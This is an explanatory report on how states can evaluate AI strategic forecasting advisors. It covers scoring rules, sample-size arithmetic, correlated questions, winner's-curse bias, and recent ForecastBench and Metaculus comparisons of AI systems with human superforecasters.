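# How states can judge AI strategic advisors when forecasts take years to resolve

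## What makes a strategic advisor good, and why is it hard to tell?

A strategic advisor is a person or system that forecasts events between states and recommends action to a government. Intelligence analysts, diplomats and military planners have long done this work. Governments now give parts of it to AI systems, mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. For example, a defence ministry might ask such a system how likely a rival is to blockade an island within five years, and what would make a blockade less likely. Suppose the system answers 15% and recommends stationing more ships near the island. The ministry must decide now how far to trust that answer, but it may take five years to learn whether the blockade happens.

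Delegating judgment in this way is an old practice. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they rely on a service to try to observe and interpret them. Anyone who delegates needs some way to tell a good delegate from a bad one.

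### What governments use AI for now

Most official statements come from the United States. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, announced that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, check drafts against the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. It has also used AI to generate an intelligence report that no human helped write, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Semafor also reports that Britain's MI6 was using AI by 2024. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help sift its data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go much faster, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help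 analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

Military planning comes closer to strategic advice. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the renamed US defence department, ordered projects on AI agents for decision support from campaign planning onwards, on AI-enabled simulation, and on deterrence. The first became Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Commanders keep every decision, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, also said in June 2026 that only people can decide which path to follow (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026).

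Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, expect models to be used next for political and strategic questions, and report that developers are already building tools to help senior officials with scenario planning. Their example is a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for deterrent options. The blockade question is similar. The memorandum, the Agent Network release and Ratcliffe's speech contain no measure of forecast accuracy. The metrics the Department of War ordered for these projects mainly cover deployment speed, usage and "mission impact".

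A government that relies on an AI strategic advisor must judge how good its own advisor is and how good its rival's is, because the rival's next move may depend on what its advisor forecasts and recommends. Ellis said that the CIA has doubled its reporting on foreign technology, partly to follow how China and other adversaries use advanced AI. A government at least has its own advisor's forecasts, but it will seldom see its rival's and may not know which model produced them.

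### Three things an advisor supplies

The 15% probability is the most measurable part of the answer. The recommendation to send ships rests on a causal forecast of how far sending them would lower that chance, other things equal, and on preferences about risk and force. AI systems differ widely in these preferences, so two advisors could agree on every probability and still give opposite advice. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, tested several models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Where the choice was simply to escalate or not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 45%. Developers have since replaced both models, and the benchmark records only preferences, because its scenarios are invented and have no outcomes to check forecasts against.

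An advisor also helps to choose the questions. The ministry asked about a blockade, but the rival might prefer to inspect every ship bound for the island, or to seize an outlying islet. A useful advisor would raise those possibilities and ask whether inspections count as a blockade, because without an agreed definition nobody can say later whether the forecast came true. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports trials in which AI systems did this badly. They assumed the existence of data that did not exist, wrote ambiguous criteria and missed the political context. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people selected for consistently high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, so it has an interest in the finding, and it gives no figures for the trials. Its observation that no benchmark tests this skill is more credible.

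### Scoring the probabilities

The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score. Count an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, and a forecaster who always states 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens.

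The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its true belief. If an advisor believes the chance of a blockade is p and states q, its expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The advisor cannot affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If the score used the plain gap instead of the squared gap, an advisor who believed the chance was 15% would expect a score of 0.255 by stating 15% and 0.15 by stating zero, so it would do best to hide the risk.

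A good score takes two separate skills. Calibration means that events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The benchmark is the base rate, or how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The invented example below covers forecasts of whether navies will exchange fire within a year in each of five maritime disputes. In the past, one in five such disputes has led to shots. Each cell holds a forecast and its squared gap.

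| Dispute | Shots fired? | Advisor A | Advisor B | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 5% (0.0025) | 40% (0.1600) | 20% (0.0400) |
| 2 | Yes | 70% (0.0900) | 95% (0.0025) | 20% (0.6400) |
| 3 | No | 30% (0.0900) | 70% (0.4900) | 20% (0.0400) |
| 4 | No | 10% (0.0100) | 50% (0.2500) | 20% (0.0400) |
| 5 | No | 10% (0.0100) | 50% (0.2500) | 20% (0.0400) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.0405** | **0.2305** | **0.1600** |

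A and B rank the disputes in the same order, with the one that led to shots at the top, so their discrimination is equal. But B's probabilities add up to about three clashes, and only one took place. This miscalibration is bad enough that B scores worse than a forecaster who gives every dispute the base rate and so has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

The Brier score splits exactly along these lines when forecasts are grouped by stated probability. It equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus s(1 − s), where s is the share of all the forecast events that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and s. Here s is 0.2, so the last term is 0.16. Both advisors get the full 0.16 for discrimination, so their scores differ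 only in calibration. With only five forecasts, luck could easily have produced these numbers. Had dispute 2 stayed quiet, A would have scored 0.12, and always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.04.

Many real officials resemble Advisor B. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) analyzes more than 60,000 probability estimates from nearly 2,000 national security officials of over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, though the officials were even more overconfident about the future. Reading about the bias for two minutes improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, almost entirely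 by making people more cautious. Some miscalibration can therefore be corrected quickly, and the officials who most need that correction are among those who would have to judge an AI advisor's work.

A base rate can also mislead, particularly when a rival influences it. Copple (2024) recounts in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that from the late 1960s Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal to rehearse an invasion of Israeli-held territory. Each exercise ended without an attack, and Israeli analysts came to expect the yearly surge of troops. In October 1973 Egypt used the exercise as cover for a real attack.

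### Four obstacles

All of this requires known outcomes, which come late on grave questions. AI systems already compete with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores people and AI systems as events unfold, includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment pointed out in spring 2026 that only a fraction had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Early results on long-range questions are also skewed. If the question is whether a blockade will happen within five years, a blockade can settle it on any day, but the absence of one settles it only at the deadline. Until then, the only such forecasts that have resolved are about events that happened, so an advisor that exaggerates every danger will look best.

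Grave events are also rare. Friedman cites earlier studies that drew on 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation, 99 forecasts by US analysts and 1,514 by a Canadian intelligence unit. These studies disagree even on whether analysts are too confident or too cautious. Rarity also makes it harder to tell advisors apart by their scores. If the true chance of a blockade is 5%, an advisor who states 5% expects a Brier score of 0.0475, and one who dismisses the danger and states zero expects 0.05, which is almost the same. A missed war counts no more toward the average score than a missed trade figure.

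Each strategic situation also happens only once. If a general gives a battle a 70% chance of success and loses, the defeat alone doesn't show whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. Friedman explains that the standard remedy is to collect all the battles given 70% and count the victories, but this requires many comparable cases with explicit probabilities. Security officials rarely state probabilities, and the most important judgments are often secret. In the island example, suppose one advisor gives a 15% chance of a blockade within five years and another gives 5%. Five years without a blockade is the most likely result on either forecast (85% and 95%), and would favour the second advisor by only about 1.1 to 1. A blockade would favour the first by 3 to 1, but that advisor could still easily have been lucky.

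The last obstacle is that advice can change the outcome it forecasts. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a study of why intelligence failures are inevitable, stressed that analysis and decision interact rather than simply following one another. Suppose the chance of a blockade really is 60% if the government does nothing. One advisor states 60%, another 10%. The government believes the first and sends ships, and the chance drops to 10%. Nine times in ten no blockade comes, and the advisor whose warning reduced the risk then scores 0.36 while the complacent one scores a better 0.01, so the useful warning looks like a false alarm. Asking for two probabilities, one with the ships and one without, clarifies what each advisor meant, but only one of the two forecasts can resolve because the government either sends the ships or doesn't.

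A warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm. American and British warnings of Russia's attack on Ukraine, issued three months ahead, avoided this problem only because they failed to prevent the invasion. If publicity or threats had deterred Moscow, the German and French officials who doubted that Putin was serious would have seemed the better judges. Apparent false alarms also have consequences. An article in Small Wars Journal points out that needless mobilisation wastes money and damages diplomatic credibility, and The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* includes a plea that people be able to act on a warning without ruining their careers if the threat does not materialise. Where they can't, advisors have a reason to understate the probability of a threat.

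Quiet can also mislead in the other direction. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, argues that Israel was surprised in October 2023 partly because its intelligence and military leaders failed to notice that their assumptions about deterring Hamas no longer held. A government would see a calm border if the threat were small, if deterrence were working, or if deterrence had lapsed but the attack had not yet come.

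When outcomes are this uninformative, officials may judge an analysis by how convincing it sounds. That test is especially weak for AI advisors. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative whether or not they are right, so analysts may give them too much weight.

### When the record outlives the model

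A human analyst who forecasts well for twenty years carries that record from one question to the next, but an AI advisor may be out of use before its first long-range forecast resolves. The Department of War wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, has made this a primary criterion for buying them, and rules out working with models that are "months or years old". Ratcliffe complained that the CIA used to take three years or more to buy and approve a technology, which was outdated by then. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months.

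This haste is reasonable because newer models are usually more capable. But a five-year forecast made in December 2026 will resolve in December 2031, by which time the ministry will probably have replaced its system several times. The forecast's score is useful for judging the current system only to the extent that it resembles the one that made the forecast. A change in training could improve a model's grasp of facts but worsen its calibration, and nobody would learn this from the old record. The Department of War also lists test and evaluation policies among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate where they slow fielding, and it wants feedback from users within days instead of years. Users can report within days whether a tool is fast and convenient, but not whether its five-year forecasts were good.

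## How many resolved forecasts does it take to tell a better advisor from a worse one?

Suppose the ministry has two advisors that forecast the same questions, and one has the lower Brier score once the questions resolve. To judge whether that advisor is really better, the ministry can compare the gap between their scores with the gap that luck alone would produce. For yes-or-no events, a little algebra gives both gaps.

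### The gap and the luck in it

Advisor A states the probability a, advisor B states b, and the true probability is p. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On one question, A's score minus B's score is

(a − X)² − (b − X)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2X)

because the X² terms cancel. A negative gap favours A. X averages p, so the expected gap is

(a − b)(a + b − 2p) = (a − p)² − (b − p)²

On average, then, each advisor pays the square of its own distance from the truth. Luck enters only through the term −2(a − b)X. The variance of X is p(1 − p), so the variance of the gap is

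4(a − b)²p(1 − p)

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) uses the same mean and variance to separate luck from skill in football prediction tournaments. Averaging the gap over N independent questions leaves its expected value unchanged and divides its standard deviation by √N.

A common standard of proof allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% "power"). If the average gap follows a bell curve, its expected size must then be about 2.8 times its standard deviation: 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%. When one advisor is exactly right and the other is off by some error, this works out at

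N ≈ 31 × p(1 − p) / error²

| True chance (advisor A's forecast) | Advisor B's forecast | Expected gap | Standard deviation per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.100 | about 780 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.0100 | 0.080 | about 500 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.0064 | 0.022 | about 96 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.0009 | 0.008 | about 680 |
| 2% | 3% | 0.0001 | 0.003 | about 6,150 |

The rare event with a 10% forecast needs the fewest questions because B is wrong by a factor of five. An advisor that puts the danger at 5% when it is 2% still overstates it two and a half times, but showing this takes nearly 700 cases. It is also easier to collect hundreds of ordinary questions with a chance near 50% than hundreds of questions about wars.

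### A 2% danger, worked through

The 2% case is closest to the ministry's problem. A given rival has a 2% chance of attacking each year. A forecasts 2% and B forecasts 10%. In a quiet year A scores 0.0004 and B scores 0.01, so A gains 0.0096 on B. In a year with an attack A scores 0.9604 and B scores 0.81, so B gains 0.1504 on A. One attack cancels A's gains from nearly sixteen quiet years, even though A gave the true probability.

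The formula requires 96 independent cases. A ministry watching a single rival would get one case a year, so it would need 96 years. It could pool many rivalries instead, but only if the rivalries are similarly dangerous and their outcomes are unrelated.

Even 96 cases are too few. About two attacks would be expected among them, and with so few events the average gap does not follow a bell curve. If every case carries the same danger, the number needed can be calculated exactly. A and B would score equally well on average if the true chance of attack were 6%, halfway between their forecasts, so to show that A is better the ministry must rule out a chance of 6% or more. If the chance were 6%, 96 cases would produce two or fewer attacks about 7% of the time, and one or none about 2% of the time. The 5% standard allows 2.5% for errors in A's favour, so the ministry can declare A better only after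 one attack or none. If the true chance is 2%, that happens 43% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 190 cases, twice what the simple formula gives.

The usual statistical test can also give false certainty. About one in seven runs of 96 cases contains no attacks. The gap between the advisors is then identical in every case, so its measured standard deviation is zero and the test result appears completely certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same failure in tests of language models. When a model gets every question right, the standard error bar has zero width. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the older Wilson interval, both of which remain sensible on small samples. In weather forecasting, Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino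 conclude in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* that establishing skill on infrequent events takes a few hundred forecasts.

Errors in recording outcomes also matter more. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% when an AI system with web search decides how questions resolved. A blockade or a border clash is easier to misrecord than a full-scale war. At a 1% error rate, 96 cases would contain about one false event alongside the two real ones.

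### Evidence as odds

The ministry may prefer to ask how far each case should shift its confidence between the two advisors. Under Bayes' rule, it should multiply the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two advisors gave to what happened. A quiet year shifts the odds towards A by a factor of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and an attack shifts them towards B by a factor of 0.10/0.02, or 5.

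Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If A is right, the average shift per case is

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.051

The unit is the nat, which measures the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so a ministry that starts with no preference needs about 58 cases on average to reach them. Results vary a good deal around that average. After 58 cases, there is a 31% chance of no attack, which leaves odds of about 140 to 1 for A. There is a 37% chance of one attack (26 to 1) and a 21% chance of two (less than 5 to 1). The average of 58 cases is smaller than 190 because the ministry here compares only two exact claims, 2% and 10%, and accepts reaching 20 to 1 on average instead of four times in five.

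These sums amount to comparing advisors by the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. MacKay shows that the Brier score penalizes a small error equally at any probability, while the log score penalizes it in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. The log score's penalty is therefore about thirteen times as large at 2% as at 50%. If the true chance of attack is 2%, the Brier score on average prefers an advisor who says 0% to one who says 5%, because 0% is closer to 2%. Under the log score, the advisor who said 0% takes an infinite penalty the first time an attack comes. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) describes a simple case of this general kind, in which the Brier score prefers the forecast that seems intuitively worse, and argues from it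 that forecasters should use another measure. However, a single misrecorded outcome can outweigh everything else in the record under the log score.

Officials will also want to check the record as each case resolves. With ordinary tests, someone who checks after every case and stops at the first "significant" result will find differences that don't exist far more than 5% of the time. The odds calculation is safer because, if B's 10% is correct, the chance that the odds ever reach 20 to 1 for A is at most one in twenty, however often anyone looks. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) extends the idea to score differences in general. Its measure of evidence, the e-value, stays valid on small samples and makes no assumption about how the events arise. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives an interval for the size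 of the gap that stays valid however often the user checks it, and tries the method on baseball and weather forecasts. Neither method corrects the skew in long-range questions that resolve early. The forecasting platform Metaculus proposes leaving such questions out of the ranking until their scheduled dates.

### Correct "no war" calls

Advisors often give a verdict, such as "no war this year", instead of a probability. The more likely an unskilled advisor would have been to give the same verdict, the weaker a correct one is as evidence of skill.

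Suppose a skilled advisor raises the alarm before 80% of wars and in 5% of quiet years, while a useless advisor never raises it. Over twenty quiet years, the skilled advisor has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of correctly predicting "no war" every year. The useless advisor is certain to do so, which means a perfect record favours the useless advisor by almost 3 to 1. Only a war could separate them decisively, because the skilled advisor would probably have warned of it and the useless one would not have.

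In 1972 the British diplomat Alexander Stirling wrote from Bahrain, in a despatch quoted by the BBC's *Parting shots*, that visitors always asked him when the revolution would come. He usually told them that it was at least a year off, and that if they asked again next year they should expect much the same answer. If the chance of revolution is 2% a year, an advisor who always gives this answer will be right 98% of the time. Israeli analysts had also been right for several years before October 1973. Paleka and colleagues advise against using the share of correct calls as a main measure, partly because it gives forecasters no reason to report honest probabilities.

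Stating probabilities helps only a little, because Brier scores on rare events lie close together, as in the blockade example. Where the chance is 2%, even perfect foresight beats a constant forecast of 2% by less than 0.02 points. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 100-question test in which half the questions concern events with a 5% chance and half concern events with a 50% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the others scores 0.125. One who always gives the rare events 5% but has moderate skill on the even-chance questions gets a better score, about 0.10. A ministry that ranks advisors by average score over a broad set of questions is therefore choosing mostly for skill on ordinary questions, and should report scores on the grave ones separately.

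### What ordinary questions can show

Ordinary questions provide more resolved forecasts, but telling forecasters apart still takes more of them than people expect. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by Metaculus researcher Bosse, tests this with a simulation. Each run drew true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and compared a perfect forecaster, who stated those probabilities exactly, with others whose forecasts contained random error. Over 50 questions, the perfect forecaster beat the worst of the others 92% of the time. It beat a forecaster half as noisy as that one, off by 6.5 percentage points on average, only 76% of the time.

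Winning is easier than winning by a statistically significant margin. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was significant less than half the time. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post that summarises the simulation, gives the worst forecaster's average error as 12.5 points and the number of questions needed for 80% power as about 200. It wrongly gives the 92% figure for a tournament of 100 questions. That figure is for 50 questions, and it would rise to about 97% with 100.

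Other calculations agree fairly well. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous 2019) simulates 100-question contests. In 87% of them, a perfect forecaster beat one whose probabilities were off by 10 percentage points, and in 78%, a forecaster off by 10 points beat one off by 15. MacKay assumes that every event has an even chance, and finds that a forecaster off by 10 points beats a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. By MacKay's rule of thumb, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before the ministry can be 95% confident that one is better. MacKay won the mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002, and says this was probably luck.

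Real contests between people and AI systems can also have too few questions to show reliably which side forecasts better. In early 2026 Metaculus compared teams of professional forecasters and top AI systems on 99 shared questions. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions and had the better overall score, but a score lead that large would arise about a quarter of the time between equally good teams.

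### Many questions about one war

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but geopolitical questions seldom are. During a war, an advisor might forecast whether a city will fall by June, whether there will be a ceasefire by September, whether a neighbour will send troops and whether the oil price will pass some threshold. An advisor who misjudges the strength of the attacking army will get most of these wrong.

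A standard formula for effective sample size measures the loss. If n questions have score gaps with an average correlation of ρ between any two, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ρ at 0.5, thirty questions about one war are worth fewer than two. Adding more barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Ninety-six questions spread evenly over four wars would be worth fewer than eight.

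Nobody knows ρ exactly, so Metaculus sets weights by judgement and simple rules. If it asks 100 identical questions, each gets a weight of 1/100. In a group of N logically linked questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three such questions count as 1.5 in total and 64 count as about six. The weights can change rankings a great deal. On an interim leaderboard from 2024, weighting lifted one AI system from 13th to 6th, mainly because three of its worst forecasts were about geomagnetic storms and no longer counted in full. Another system, with more than 100 forecasts, fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus admits that the weights are partly subjective, but they are better than treating every question as independent, which is also a judgement.

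Statistical corrections for clustered questions need several clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction still gives error bars that are too small when the sample is small. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a study of how to plan tests of language models, points out that no method can estimate how much results vary between sources if all the questions come from one source. Likewise, a hundred resolved questions about the war in Ukraine cannot show how much an advisor's skill would change in a crisis over Taiwan.

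Correlation also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. In their simplified version, a hidden fair coin decides whether every later flip has a 2/3 chance of heads or of tails. The honest forecast for each later flip is 50%, which earns an average log score of −0.69. A forecaster who always gives heads a 2/3 chance earns −0.64 if the later flips favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails. One who always gives tails a 2/3 chance gets the reverse. Over a long run of flips, one of the gamblers will almost certainly win and the honest forecaster will finish between them. For a state, the hidden coin might be whether a ceasefire holds. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a fresh forecasting date for each, so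 that no single event decides all the results.

### Why the top scorer is probably overrated

A ministry choosing an advisor will test more than two. Suppose it tests ten equally good advisors, each with a long-run Brier score of 0.200, and luck scatters their measured scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.010. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations from the middle, so the winner will score about 0.185. Beating the average by 0.015 looks like real skill, because it is roughly the gap between a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right and one whose probabilities are off by 12 percentage points. But the winner's expected score on the next set of questions is still 0.200. With a hundred equally good candidates, the winner would score about 0.175.

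The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted in an online entry titled *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The option that looks best will, on average, look 0.85 better than it is. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one introduces a bias.

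*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck inflated the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points on 14 public tests of AI systems. The tests cover tasks such as programming and customer service, but not forecasting. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two systems shared the lead with 79.2%, which the paper estimates was about 0.9 points too high. Thirteen of the 173 systems were too close to the top to rank reliably. The record on that test rose thirteen times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Top scores on forecasting tests should be inflated at least as much, since the outcome of an event adds luck that a software task does not have. Forecasting tests can also have many entries, which makes a lucky top score more likely. ForecastBench, for example, lists 527.

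The winner of a forecasting tournament may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous simulated a tournament of 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points. After 100 questions, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the top few never won. The best contestants make nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more, and with so many of them, a few will have erred in the direction that events happened to take. When Aldous assumed that even the best contestants were off by 15 points, the winners were more often among the most skilled, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous notes that the simulation exaggerates by treating contestants' errors as independent, while real forecasters read the same news and tend to err together. Real tournaments also find lasting skill, as superforecasters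 chosen for one year's results stayed accurate in later years, across hundreds of questions.

Rewarding only first place can make it even harder to tell better advisors from worse ones. MacKay notes that a proper scoring rule then no longer rewards honesty, because contestants just behind the leader are more likely to win if they risk extreme forecasts. A ministry that awards its contract to whoever tops a single leaderboard gives developers the same incentive.

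One remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and measure it on another. Metaculus picks its team of AI systems using questions that the professionals did not answer, then compares the two teams on questions that both answered. This is practical for a ministry with several hundred questions but not for one with a dozen past crises. The alternative is to discount the winner's lead. If true skill among the candidates has a standard deviation of 0.005 and luck has a standard deviation of 0.010, only a fifth of any lead over the average should last, because 0.005² / (0.005² + 0.010²) is 0.2. A lead of 0.015 then shrinks to 0.003. The ministry has to estimate how much the candidates really differ in skill, and if it has tested them only once, that estimate will be partly a guess.

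## How good are AI forecasters on questions that resolve within months?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench and Metaculus tournaments, which together have produced far more resolved questions than one ministry could collect. However, few of those questions resemble the blockade question.

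### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark made up of yes-or-no questions issued in rounds of 500. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These platforms combine many people's bets or forecasts into a running probability, which the benchmark treats as a market price. Epoch AI notes that systems cannot have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are submitted.

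ForecastBench entrants join at different times and face different questions. A weak forecaster could score well on easy questions, so the benchmark subtracts each question's difficulty from the Brier score on it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs the method from the benchmark's public code. For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the price implies a 30% chance of an event, a system forecasts 20%, and the event does not happen. The price's squared error is 0.09 and the system's is 0.04, so the system's adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the system beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from entrants' results.

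The published figure is the Brier Index, which puts the adjusted score on a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty))

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. In August 2026 the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions was −0.0173 and the average difficulty was 0.0769, which gives an index of 75.6. An entrant's overall score is the unweighted average of its indexes on market and dataset questions.

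A new system joins the main ranking after 50 days. Before then, it can appear on a preliminary board that covers only dataset questions, once at least 225 of them have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. Good Judgment pointed out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April. The institute found that rankings on market questions settle after about 50 days, though even then only about 70% of the top quarter keep their places.

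### The July 2026 result

In April 2026 the superforecasters still ranked first overall and led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

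The institute's p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. A high p-value shows only that the data cannot separate the two sides, not that they are equal, and 0.14 is mild evidence that a gap remains. The superforecasters were still in the top row of the institute's posted score table, which *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces. The institute says that the wide, overlapping error bars fit parity better than an AI lead.

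On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about novel events. On the preliminary board of dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. This is less surprising, because forecasters can do well on those questions by looking up long data series and working out base rates.

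The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would settle several of the disputes about this result. It appears to have published none by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), a survey of the field from 19 November, still relies on the July post.

### Metaculus

The Metaculus Cup is an open seasonal competition in which people and AI systems (bots) forecast the same questions. On 20 August 2026, a bot named laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points. Two people came next, with 621 and 588 points, followed by two more bots. In September, an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

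The win is weak evidence of which forecaster is best. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a season has only about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. Bots also held five of the top ten places in August, which is harder to explain by luck, although their forecasts are probably not independent. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best people on political questions. He now thinks they are close, but he compares the Cups to exhibition matches.

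The second contest, FutureEval, is a stricter comparison. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same period, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. Metaculus then combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, mostly by taking the median, and does the same for the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

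*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. They would have had the same lead if they had given the actual outcome 50.1% each time and the bots had given it 50%. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. A year earlier the lead was 20 points, which corresponds to 61% against 50%. The table gives the bots' score in each season, with the intervals for 2024 and 2025 taken from Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026*.

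| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could actually be ahead by several points. The change between spring and summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The bots had shown no steady progress against the professionals before their large improvement between mid-2025 and early 2026.

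Those scores are for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about what the best ten scored in 2024, so a ministry that buys an ordinary AI forecaster should not expect the results of the best ones. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. In spring, the bot team did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but Metaculus cautions that these samples are small. Only nine questions were multiple-choice.

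### Is the human baseline fair?

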